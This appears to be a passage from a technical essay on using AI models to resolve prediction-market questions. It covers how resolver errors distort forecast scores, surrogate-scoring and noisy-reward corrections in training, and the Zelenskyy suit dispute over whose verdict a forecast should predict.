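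The test also relied on the prompt alone to limit the models to information from before the vote, so a model could have come across a page that reported the outcome. It is unclear, too, what should count as a good result. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets resolved no. If the disputed markets had a similar split, a resolver that always answered no would have beaten the weakest of the five models.

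### Can anyone spot a future dispute in the wording?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They took 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave the models the rules, some timestamps and twelve worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

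Even the best of these results would be of little use for screening. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones. On a platform where 0.4% of markets are disputed, only about one in 150 flagged markets would be disputed, compared with one in 250 markets picked at random.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes mostly come from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. GPT-4o's score is too far below 50% to be bad luck on 1,098 markets, and reversing all its answers would have given 60%, the best result of the four. The text therefore seems to contain some information about which markets will be disputed, which GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way. One possible explanation is that popular markets have longer, more careful rules, which make them look safe, but also have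 more money at stake, which makes a challenge worthwhile.

Screening for ambiguity may still be useful despite this result. If most disputes concern proposals made too early, a model could identify every ambiguous rule and still predict disputes badly. A fairer test would use only disputes over content and compare markets with similar trading volumes.

Some flaws are visible long before the outcome. The trading study *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded a Kalshi market whose outcome depended on which ranking of AI models the operator chose to consult. Rankings such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis can disagree on the same day, so knowledge of AI models would not have been enough to settle the question. A screener can catch this flaw by asking who or what decides the answer. In the sample from Bosse and colleagues, a screener would have had to open the named source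 and check that it published the right figure. Their screening agents were told to do this, but two such questions still got through.

### Voting and debate among models

Several models might correct each other's mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions from a benchmark that Nel (2025) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* The resolvers were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model, listed as GPT-5 Nano in Kota's text but GPT-4o in the tables. All three were small or dated by 2026 standards. For each question, they received the same search results, up to ten, and had to answer yes or no.

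| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then a vote | 76.1% |

Majority voting barely helped because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

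One reason is that the models shared their evidence. A question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* resolved yes, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered no. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, the search returned only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a reported crossing as evidence that there hadn't been one. The Gemini agents made the same mistake with the sanctions list. Kota notes that the models could not answer that there was too little evidence, whereas UMA's own AI resolver can answer "Too Early".

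In the debate version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning and then answered again. Kota attributes the poor result to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones, but the counts don't support this explanation. Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The models were already only about 76% accurate in the first round, before they read each other's reasoning. Something else must have lowered their accuracy, perhaps the different prompts. The experiment shows that debate didn't help, but it doesn't show that debate did harm.

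#### When to trust a unanimous answer

Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. The majority was right 88% of the time when all three models agreed and 58% when they split. On 563 questions, 47% of the set, all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91. Accuracy was 97.9% on those questions and about 70% on the rest. Kota proposes that an AI system settle the first group automatically and send the others to people.

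The 97.9% figure may be slightly too high, because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions. It also reflects the choice of questions as much as the resolver's skill, since models tend to be confident about well-reported events. That is fine for settling markets, as long as someone handles the remaining 53% of questions.

A benchmark that dropped those questions would lose many of its hard ones. If models have more trouble confirming a yes than assuming a no, it would also drop true yeses more often than true nos. The best forecast would then be lower than the true probability, by the argument about annulment in the previous section.

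### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in their questions, resolvers and standards of truth. The table also includes Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, a test by a company that sells data to blockchain applications.

| Test | Questions | Resolver | Standard of truth | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 from a screened set | Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Opus 4.5 for disagreements | One expert's resolution | 96% |
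| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | DeepSeek-V3.1 with web search | Final outcome after a dispute | 89.6% |
| Chainlink | 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes | GPT-4o with web search | Polymarket's resolution | 89.3% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Three models voting on fixed evidence | Kalshi's settlement | 83.4% |

Surprisingly, the models did better on disputed markets than on Kota's ordinary ones. If most of the disputes were about early proposals, many of those markets probably became easy to resolve once the event was over. Wen and colleagues' models could also keep searching, while Kota's had only the results of one search. Bosse and colleagues had the strongest models but also the most favorable questions, because an agent had already approved each one as resolvable by AI.

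Accuracy varies widely by subject. Kota's weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 79% of political ones, 66% of cryptocurrency ones and 58% of those about companies. Kota reports that Chainlink's resolver was right on 99.7% of sports questions, 84% of political ones and 85% of cryptocurrency ones. The two tests' results differ even within a subject, so the mix of subjects can't explain the whole gap. Chainlink's resolver probably benefited from being tested on heavily traded markets, which get more press coverage.

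Only Bosse and colleagues had somebody check the answers independently of a platform, and only for 100 questions. Kalshi's settlement decides who gets paid, but it can be wrong or debatable, and a resolver that disagreed with it would still be marked wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports 98.2% accuracy for the answers that people propose to UMA and 89.3% for GPT-4o in Chainlink's test. If the human figure was likewise scored against UMA's own final record, any wrong proposal that nobody challenged counts as correct.

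One comparison in Kota's results is misleading. Kota lists Claude Opus 4.5's 69.3% as the best earlier score on the benchmark, but in Nel's test the model was forecasting events it could not yet know about. Resolving questions is a different task, and models should do better at it because they can read news of what happened.

All the resolvers in the table use models released in 2025 or earlier, so current models are probably better. The closest evidence from late 2026 comes from Fan and colleagues, who used Composer 2.5, an agent model from the code editor Cursor, to find when events such as military strikes were first publicly reported. Comparing those dates with each market's deadline gave the same resolution as Polymarket for 98% of the markets.

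This result is encouraging, but the task is easier than resolving questions in general. Fan and colleagues studied only events that had happened, so the agent never had to establish that an event had not happened. They began with 256 events and kept 208, dropping those for which the searches still disagreed by more than six hours or the date conflicted with the market. They also checked many of the dates by hand. A full test would include obscure events that did not happen and questions that should be annulled, the cases where the older agents did worst.

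Until somebody runs such a test, human checking is worth the time. Checking the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take one person about 28 hours at 13 minutes each, compared with 325 hours for all 1,499. The organiser should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because the agents can all make the same mistake.

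## What do errors in recorded outcomes do to scores, and can they be corrected?

Human checks reduce the number of wrong verdicts, but some will stay in the record. Let e₁ be the chance that the resolver records a true yes as no, and e₀ the chance that it records a true no as yes. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of q should then expect a recorded yes with probability

(1 − e₁)q + e₀(1 − q).

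A proper scoring rule compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened. If 5% of events that happen are recorded as not happening, and 5% of those that don't are recorded as happening, a forecaster who is 99% sure of an event does best by reporting 94.1%. With these error rates, the best report is always between 5% and 95%.

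Errors in recorded outcomes distort forecasts of rare events the most, relative to the true chance. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the forecast with the best expected score is 5.1% if the resolver records 5% of true noes as yeses. Even if the resolver records only 1% of true noes as yeses, the best forecast is about 1.1%, eleven times the true chance.

How much a forecaster gains by adjusting for recording errors depends on the score. When both error rates are 5%, a forecaster who honestly reports 99% instead of 94.1% loses only 0.0024 per question on average under the Brier score. Under the log score it loses 0.057, which is about as large as the whole penalty it would expect at 99% if every outcome were recorded correctly. Organisers who use the log score therefore need more accurate outcome records than those who use the Brier score.

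### Accurate forecasters lose more

Suppose both error rates equal e, and let d be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome. The Brier score is d² if the verdict is right and (1 − d)² if it is wrong, so its expected value is

(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d).

Averaged over many questions, the errors add a penalty of e(1 − 2d) to the score, where d is now the mean distance. At an error rate of 5%, the penalty is 0.04 for a forecaster with a mean distance of 0.1, and 0.02 for a less accurate and less decisive forecaster with a mean distance of 0.3.

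That difference of 0.02 is larger than some of the gaps between leading AI systems, and between the best of them and top human forecasters. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which was 0.015 better than GPT-5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model 0.017 behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on the ForecastBench benchmark. It equated that gap with about a year of progress.

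But models with similar scores usually have similar mean distances too. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected distance of 2p(1 − p) and an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so a calibrated forecaster's mean distance is twice its Brier score B. Its measured score is therefore

e + (1 − 4e)B.

Random errors in recorded outcomes shrink the gaps between calibrated forecasters' scores but don't change their expected ranking. At an error rate of 5%, the gaps shrink by 20%, so a true lead of 0.015 would look like 0.012.

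Errors in recorded outcomes can reverse rankings when one forecaster hedges. Suppose each event in a set has a 95% chance, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 88%. Scored against the true outcomes, their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0524, where lower is better. If 5% of yes outcomes and 5% of no outcomes are recorded wrongly, 90.5% of events are recorded as yes on average. The expected scores become 0.0880 and 0.0866, so the hedging forecaster ranks first.

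An error rate of 5% is probably too high for a well-run benchmark. Only two of the 100 hand-checked questions had a yes recorded as no or the reverse, and a 2% rate shrinks gaps by 8%. ForecastBench also takes some questions from databases, according to Epoch AI, which should make it less likely that a resolver misreads the news.

Sampling error now looks like a bigger obstacle to ranking the best forecasters than errors in recorded outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots at Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, on a different scale from the Brier score. The p-value was 0.935, so the difference is almost no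 evidence that either group is better.

### What happens to a calibration plot

A calibration plot sets stated probabilities against how often the events then happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If 5% of the events that happened are recorded as not happening, and 5% of those that didn't happen are recorded as happening, the points lie on a flatter line, which a reader would mistake for overconfidence. Events given 99% appear to happen 94.1% of the time, those given 90% appear to happen 86% of the time, and those given 1% appear to happen 5.9% of the time.

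The effect is easier to see on a plot than in the calibration term of the Brier score. For a calibrated forecaster, such errors add at most 0.05², or 0.0025, to that term. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested had calibration terms between 0.013 and 0.026, so symmetric errors of this size would explain less than a fifth of even the lowest.

One-sided errors could do more harm. If the resolver wrongly records some yeses as noes, any forecaster will look too inclined to say yes. Those models gave average probabilities between 0.37 and 0.42, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. For such errors to explain the whole gap, the resolver would have had to miss at least 21% of true yeses. The hand-checked sample makes that unlikely, so the models probably did lean towards yes.

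### The surrogate scoring rule

An organiser who knows the error rates can undo their effect on average. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper score S and write J for convenience as 1 − e₀ − e₁. (The symbol J comes from later work on noisy rewards.) The corrected scores are

recorded yes: [(1 − e₀)S(p, yes) − e₁S(p, no)] / J

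recorded no: [(1 − e₁)S(p, no) − e₀S(p, yes)] / J

Each recorded outcome earns its ordinary score, scaled up, minus a share of the score for the opposite outcome.

To see why this works, suppose the true answer is yes. The resolver records yes with probability 1 − e₁ and no with probability e₁. Weighting the two corrected scores accordingly gives two terms in S(p, no), −(1 − e₁)e₁/J and +e₁(1 − e₁)/J, which cancel. The coefficient of S(p, yes) is

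[(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / J = (1 − e₀ − e₁) / J = 1.

The expected corrected score is therefore S(p, yes). The same steps with the labels swapped give S(p, no) when the true answer is no. The forecaster's expected score is the same as it would be with a perfect resolver, so honest reporting is again best. This correction uses the same method as the left inverse for records such as "A or B", but applies it to records that are sometimes false.

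For example, suppose a resolver misses 10% of true yeses and invents a yes for 2% of true noes, so J is 0.88. A forecast of 0.9 has an ordinary Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. The corrected scores are

recorded yes: (0.98 × 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.81) / 0.88 = −0.081

recorded no: (0.90 × 0.81 − 0.02 × 0.01) / 0.88 = 0.828

If the event happened, the average is 0.9 × (−0.081) + 0.1 × 0.828 = 0.01. If it did not, the average is 0.02 × (−0.081) + 0.98 × 0.828 = 0.81. Both match the ordinary scores. The negative Brier score offsets the high (bad) scores the forecaster receives when the forecast was right and the record was wrong.

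The Brier score allows a simpler correction. The organiser can keep the squared difference and replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with (1 − e₀)/J and −e₀/J. With 5% error rates in both directions, a recorded yes counts as 1.056 and a recorded no as −0.056. The resulting score differs from Liu and Chen's only by an amount the forecaster can't affect.

### The price in variance

The corrected scores for a recorded yes and a recorded no differ by [S(p, yes) − S(p, no)]/J. Dividing by J widens the ordinary gap between the two scores, so the variance grows with 1/J². The number of questions needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the variance. The table compares the variance of the corrected Brier score with the variance under a perfect record, for a forecaster who correctly gives every event a 90% chance.

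| Both error rates | J | Variance compared with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 5.9 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 68 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 276 times |

When e₀ + e₁ equals 1, J is zero and the formula must fail, because a recorded yes is equally likely whether the true outcome is yes or no, so the record carries no information. When the sum exceeds 1, the record is informative again, but a recorded yes is now more likely if the true outcome is no.

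At low error rates, the correction is worth using despite its drawback. Without errors, the honest forecaster who says 0.7 needs about 340 questions to establish a lead over a rival who always says 0.6. With 5% uncorrected errors, it needs about 970, because the errors lower the recorded frequency from 0.7 to 0.68, which favours the rival. With the correction, it needs about 430.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

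Suppose the organiser corrects with estimated rates ê₀ and ê₁. If r is the real chance of a recorded yes, the best report becomes

(r − ê₀) / (1 − ê₀ − ê₁),

or the nearest permitted probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. When the estimates are right, it equals q.

Overestimating the error rates is more dangerous than underestimating them. If the true rates are 2% and the organiser assumes 5%, a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely scores best on average by reporting 92.7%, and one whose belief exceeds about 97% scores best by reporting certainty. Under the log score, the second forecaster's expected reward grows without limit as the report approaches certainty. If the true rates are 5% and the organiser assumes 2%, a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely scores best by reporting 95.9%, which is closer to that belief than the 94.1% they would report without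 any correction. An organiser who is unsure of the error rates should therefore use a low estimate.

A human-checked sample of 100 questions is too small to supply the error rates for this correction, which goes wrong when the rates it uses are a few points too high. If the 100 questions that the expert resolved had the same mix of answers as the full set, then after removing the three that needed annulment, about 28 were true yeses and 69 were true noes, with one error in each group. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18% for e₁ and from 0.3% to 8% for e₀.

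Estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points requires about 460 questions whose true answer is yes. Since 29% of questions resolve yes, the expert would have to check nearly 1,600 at random, which is more than the whole set.

### When errors are not random

The correction also assumes that the same error rates apply to every question. Liu and Chen defend this as a reasonable approximation for the human judgements they studied, but it suits AI resolvers poorly because they make the most errors on obscure questions. Suppose a resolver makes no errors on half the questions and errs 10% of the time on the rest, whether the true answer is yes or no. If an organiser applies the average rate of 5% to every question, a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely can expect the best score by reporting 94% on the easy questions and 86% on the hard ones. Forecasters then learn to exaggerate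 their confidence about well-covered events and hedge about obscure ones. Using separate rates for each type of question would help, but estimating them would require a larger sample.

The most serious problem is the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, errors are unrelated to what the forecaster knows. An AI forecaster and an AI resolver may read the same news and miss the same events. In a hypothetical set of events, all of them happened but 10% went unreported. A forecaster who relies on news gives 0.9 to the reported events and 0.1 to the others. A second forecaster consults the original databases and gives 0.9 to all of them. The resolver also relies on news, so e₁ is 10% and e₀ is zero.

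| Forecaster | Brier score against the truth | Against the record | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on news | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Consults databases | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The recorded outcomes put the worse forecaster ahead by 0.08, and the correction doesn't change that gap, even though the organiser used the right error rate. The formula deducts the same allowance for missed events from both forecasters' scores, so it doesn't account for one forecaster's tendency to miss the same events as the resolver.

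A human-checked sample is more useful here for correcting the average score directly than for estimating error rates. The organiser can score every forecast against the recorded outcomes, then rescore the checked questions using the human answers. Adding the average change on the checked questions to the overall average gives the corrected score. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is right on average whatever the pattern of errors, provided the organiser picks the checked questions at random and the human answers are correct.

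Checking a sample of verdicts is also reasonably precise for comparing models. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, and two models' forecasts differ by 0.15 on those questions, checking 100 questions gives the correction to the gap between their scores a standard error of about 0.004. That is small enough to be useful when one model leads by 0.015, though a sample with two errors gives only a rough estimate of the standard error.

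Some projects can check only a few of the outcomes they forecast. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes using surrogate scoring rules in a programme to rate about 3,000 publications, where other teams would test only about 250 claims. Scoring then has to use forecasters' own reports in place of recorded outcomes, as a later section discusses.

### Correcting the rewards in training

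Developers who train language models on mathematics and code have the same problem, because the programs that check the models' answers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

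*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the shifted outcomes from the Brier shortcut as rewards. The reward is (1 − e₀)/J instead of 1 for an accepted answer, and −e₀/J instead of 0 for a rejected one. This change alone has no effect under standard GRPO, which cancels any shift or stretch by subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. The researchers therefore either drop the division or divide by an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had.

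They estimated the error rates from about 1,500 school mathematics problems, half with correct answers and half with answers they had deliberately made wrong. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. Across two small models and two reward models, the gains without the division ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. On programming problems, they were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

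These results are encouraging, but spoiled answers may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so the estimate of e₀ could be too low. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the training omitted clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. Some of the damage that the correction repaired may therefore have come from the training setup.

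The variance problem also appears in the experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards for wrong answers and 50% of those for right ones, which left J at 0.1. The correction raised a small Qwen model from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with the 74.3% it reached with clean rewards.

A related correction method did less well in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). The wrong reference answers in this test came from a model, so they matched errors the model already tended to make, which is the shared blind spot again. With half the references wrong, the method did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when given the true error rate. It also gave no consistent improvement on human mistakes in training data for turning questions into database queries, where 62% of a sample of 600 examples contained errors. Repairing that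 data did help, as models trained on the faulty version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on a repaired one.

#### Why forecasting is less forgiving

Several studies suggest that training can work despite many random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that as long as J is positive, errors mostly slow learning down rather than change its final result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a programming model reached a peak test score of 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.896 when the checker rejected half of all correct programs. But each setting had only one or two runs, and the model still reached 0.781 with both error rates at 50%, which makes the checker's verdicts random, so much of the score evidently didn't depend on them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, however, found that a gap in accuracy persisted even with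 substantially more computation.

The optimistic result for mathematics doesn't carry over to calibration, even if it is right. In mathematics, a correct solution still scores higher on average than a wrong one when the checker errs at random, so the best answer stays the same. In forecasting, the answer is itself a probability. Random errors move the best-scoring probability from 99% to 94.1%, so more training brings the model closer to the wrong number.

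The corrected Brier score would fix this in principle, but standard GRPO would largely cancel the correction here as well. All attempts at one question share the same verdict. If their probabilities are close together, replacing an outcome of 1 with 1.056 mainly scales up the differences between their rewards, and GRPO undoes this when it divides by the spread of those rewards. A developer would need to drop that division, as El Mansouri and colleagues do in one version of their method.

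Another option is to avoid recorded outcomes altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small models to match the current prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. Levy's main concern was luck, since a forecast of one in six for a die roll is correct but never earns the highest reward. In a simulation with outcomes drawn at random from known probabilities, one run learned nearly as well as a model given the probabilities, while another learned little more than the answer format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on market prices came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

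Using market prices instead of single outcomes removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of wrong verdicts, because traders are paid according to the verdict. If they expect 5% of verdicts to be wrong whether or not the event happens, a share in an event that is 99% likely should cost about 94 cents. A model trained on that price will learn the same distorted probability.

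## Should a forecast predict the event or the verdict?

Correcting for errors in the record assumes that a careful checker could find the true answer. In the 2025 dispute over Volodymyr Zelenskyy's clothes, everyone could see the photographs, but people still disagreed about the true answer.

### The suit

Since the Russian invasion, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothing even at formal events. On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before July. The rules, copied in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, required authentic images of him "wearing a suit", taken and released by 30 June. They listed the source as "a consensus of credible reporting" but didn't define a suit.

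On 24 June, Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. Most media outlets called this a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account did too. One member of the UMA community argued that the media coverage settled the matter, because the criteria depended on what the media believed and not on what the voters believed. Others replied that the jacket was more stylised than a suit jacket, that there was no tie, and that UMA had already ruled that a similar outfit in May wasn't a suit.

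UMA's token holders voted three times, with 92.74% and then 93.76% for "no suit yet" and finally 93.25% for no, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market resolved no on 8 July after $242 million of trading, about a quarter of the $972 million that Wen and colleagues counted across all 558 disputed markets. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the deadline. By then, what Zelenskyy had worn was already known and only the ruling was in doubt.

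Losing traders alleged that large token holders had rigged the vote. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, too few to produce a 93% majority alone, and The Defiant reported no proof of manipulation. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur argued that voters want their tokens to keep their value, which a rigged system would destroy.

A better objection is that UMA penalizes voters who end up in the minority. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* argues that once "no" looked likely to win, voters had a reason to back it whatever they believed. UMA keeps votes secret until polling ends, but the voters all knew about the May ruling. A 93% majority would be expected if nearly everyone thought the outfit wasn't a suit, but also if nearly everyone expected the others to vote "no".

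### What the score rewards

A forecaster in May could have tried to predict what Zelenskyy would wear, whether those clothes would meet the written criteria, or what UMA's voters would decide. The answers usually agree, but any of them can differ from the others. In 2006, for example, the betting exchange Tradesports ran a market on a North Korean missile launch. North Korea launched missiles, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

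Forecasters can also misjudge the resolver. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. After a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet, traders agreed that the operation didn't count as entering, and the price fell to nearly zero. UMA, the resolver, then resolved the market as yes. A standard statistical test of trading skill classed the traders who had bet on no as unskilled, although they had followed the news and only misjudged how UMA would interpret one phrase.

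A score computed from verdicts can't distinguish these kinds of mistake. As with outcome noise, the best report under such a score is the probability that the resolver will record yes. What happened and what the criteria say matter only to the extent that they affect that probability.

Having an expert check a sample of verdicts is the remedy for outcome noise, but it doesn't help here. An expert who checked the suit market would be judging the same photographs against the same undefined word, so the result would only be another verdict.

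Traders seem to have understood that they were predicting the voters' verdict. According to the Polymarket Guide, a yes share never cost more than 20 cents in the final window. As a forecast, 0.20 had a Brier score of 0.04. If the voters had followed the press, the same forecast about the same jacket would have scored 0.64.

### Two readings and one number

Suppose that, before the summit, a forecaster sees two ways to read "suit". On the loose reading, any tailored jacket with suit trousers counts, and there is a 0.9 chance that Zelenskyy will wear one in time. On the strict reading, only a conventional business suit with a tie counts, and the chance is 0.1. The forecaster gives a 0.7 chance that the resolver will use the loose reading and 0.3 that it will use the strict one. The best report is

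0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Someone else might also report 0.66 on a question with clear criteria, such as whether a river will pass a certain height. In the ambiguous case, though, most of the doubt is about how the resolver will read the question's wording. The forecaster there expects a Brier score of 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. If the resolver announced its reading in advance, the forecaster would report 0.9 or 0.1 and expect a score of 0.09 either way.

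Suppose the forecaster instead learns exactly what Zelenskyy will wear. Any outfit that passes the strict reading also passes the loose one, so the outfit has a 0.1 chance of passing both, a 0.1 chance of passing neither, and a 0.8 chance of passing only the loose one. In that last case the forecaster reports 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Learning which reading applies removes 60% of the original expected penalty, while learning the outfit removes 25%. A reader who sees only the 0.66 forecast can't tell whether to consult an expert on Zelenskyy or an expert on UMA.

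The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are the probabilities that the resolver will use the loose or the strict reading. A forecaster who is certain that the loose reading is correct should still report 0.66, because the resolver might use the strict one. Reporting 0.9 instead would add 0.24², or about 0.06, to the expected penalty.

### The case for each target

The best argument for predicting the verdict is that only the verdict can be checked. A forecaster who predicts "what really happens" can blame every bad score on the resolver, and two forecasters can't be compared if they read the question differently.

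Legal theorists have debated a similar question. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, which is what a client wants from a lawyer. H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this definition is incomplete, because a judge deciding a case isn't predicting their own decision. Hart compared the judge to the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but who is still supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong.

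Hart's objection matters for forecasting too, because forecasters can try to predict the verdict only if the resolver is doing something other than predicting it. UMA's penalty makes that less likely by giving voters a financial reason to predict one another's votes. Several people told DL News that the penalty discourages token holders from voting for what they believe is true.

People who use forecasts usually care about the event. In June 2026 the US and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that a market on a peace deal then stalled because its rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. A shipping company deciding whether to send a tanker through the strait needs to know whether anyone will fire on it. That decision doesn't depend on how token holders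 interpret "permanent", and a low market price could mislead the company badly. Skill at predicting events is also useful on other platforms, unlike knowledge of one resolver's habits, which a model can learn in training.

But the event "as ordinarily understood" may not have a clear answer either. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a similar problem with a market on whether Polymarket's own US platform would go "live" that year. The company had launched it only for a small group of testers.

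A forecaster can avoid choosing by reporting the probability of each reading of the question and the probability of yes under that reading. In the example, the organiser scores the combined forecast of 0.66, while the reader uses 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which reading fits their purpose. This seems the best format when someone will act on the forecast and the criteria are truly ambiguous. For a question about a published number, it would only add work.

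Different beliefs can produce the same total, so the verdict alone is not enough to score such a forecast. Equal weights on readings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.42 also give 0.66. The resolver would have to publish the reading it used and the answer under each reading. The organiser could then score the choice of reading and the two answers as three separate yes-or-no questions, each with a proper scoring rule. If the outfit passed only the loose reading and the resolver chose the strict one, the forecaster would score 0.01 on each answer and 0.49 on the reading. These scores would show that the forecaster judged the outfit well but misjudged which reading the resolver would choose. A score based only on the 0.66 forecast would be 0.44 and would not separate those two judgements.

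The readings also have to be listed in advance, which in the suit dispute would have meant covering at least the tie, the cut of the jacket and the role of the press. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* identifies no method for telling from trades whether people foresaw an event or how the criteria would be read, and expresses doubt that the distinction is meaningful there. That is reasonable for prices, which combine both, but a forecaster can be asked about the event and the reading separately.

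An easy first step with AI forecasters is to read their reasoning. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, treats arguments about what a question means as a sign that its criteria are too loose. Its example is "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which may happen months apart.

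### Belief in a vague claim

Splitting a forecast into one part for each reading of the question works if each reading is clear. But jackets vary gradually, and there may be no exact point at which an outfit becomes a suit. Philosophers call words like "suit" vague, and they disagree about what it means to be 60% confident that a borderline outfit is a suit when you can see every detail of it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 chance to a conventional suit, 0.3 to military clothing, and 0.5 to a borderline outfit like the one in The Hague.

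Nicholas J. J. Smith, in *Degree of Belief Is Expected Truth Value* (2010), holds that claims can be true to a degree, and that a person's confidence in a claim should be the degree of truth they expect it to have. If it is 0.6 true that the borderline outfit is a suit, the forecast should be 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. This number covers both uncertainty about what Zelenskyy will wear and vagueness about what to call it.

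J. Robert G. Williams asks what accurate belief requires if some claims are neither simply true nor simply false. He starts from the philosopher James Joyce's argument that if a person's confidence levels break the laws of probability, some other set is closer to the truth however things turn out. In *Gradational Accuracy and Nonclassical Semantics* (2012), Williams shows that the argument still works with other truth values but supports different laws. In each case, rational confidence levels are weighted averages of the possible patterns of truth values.

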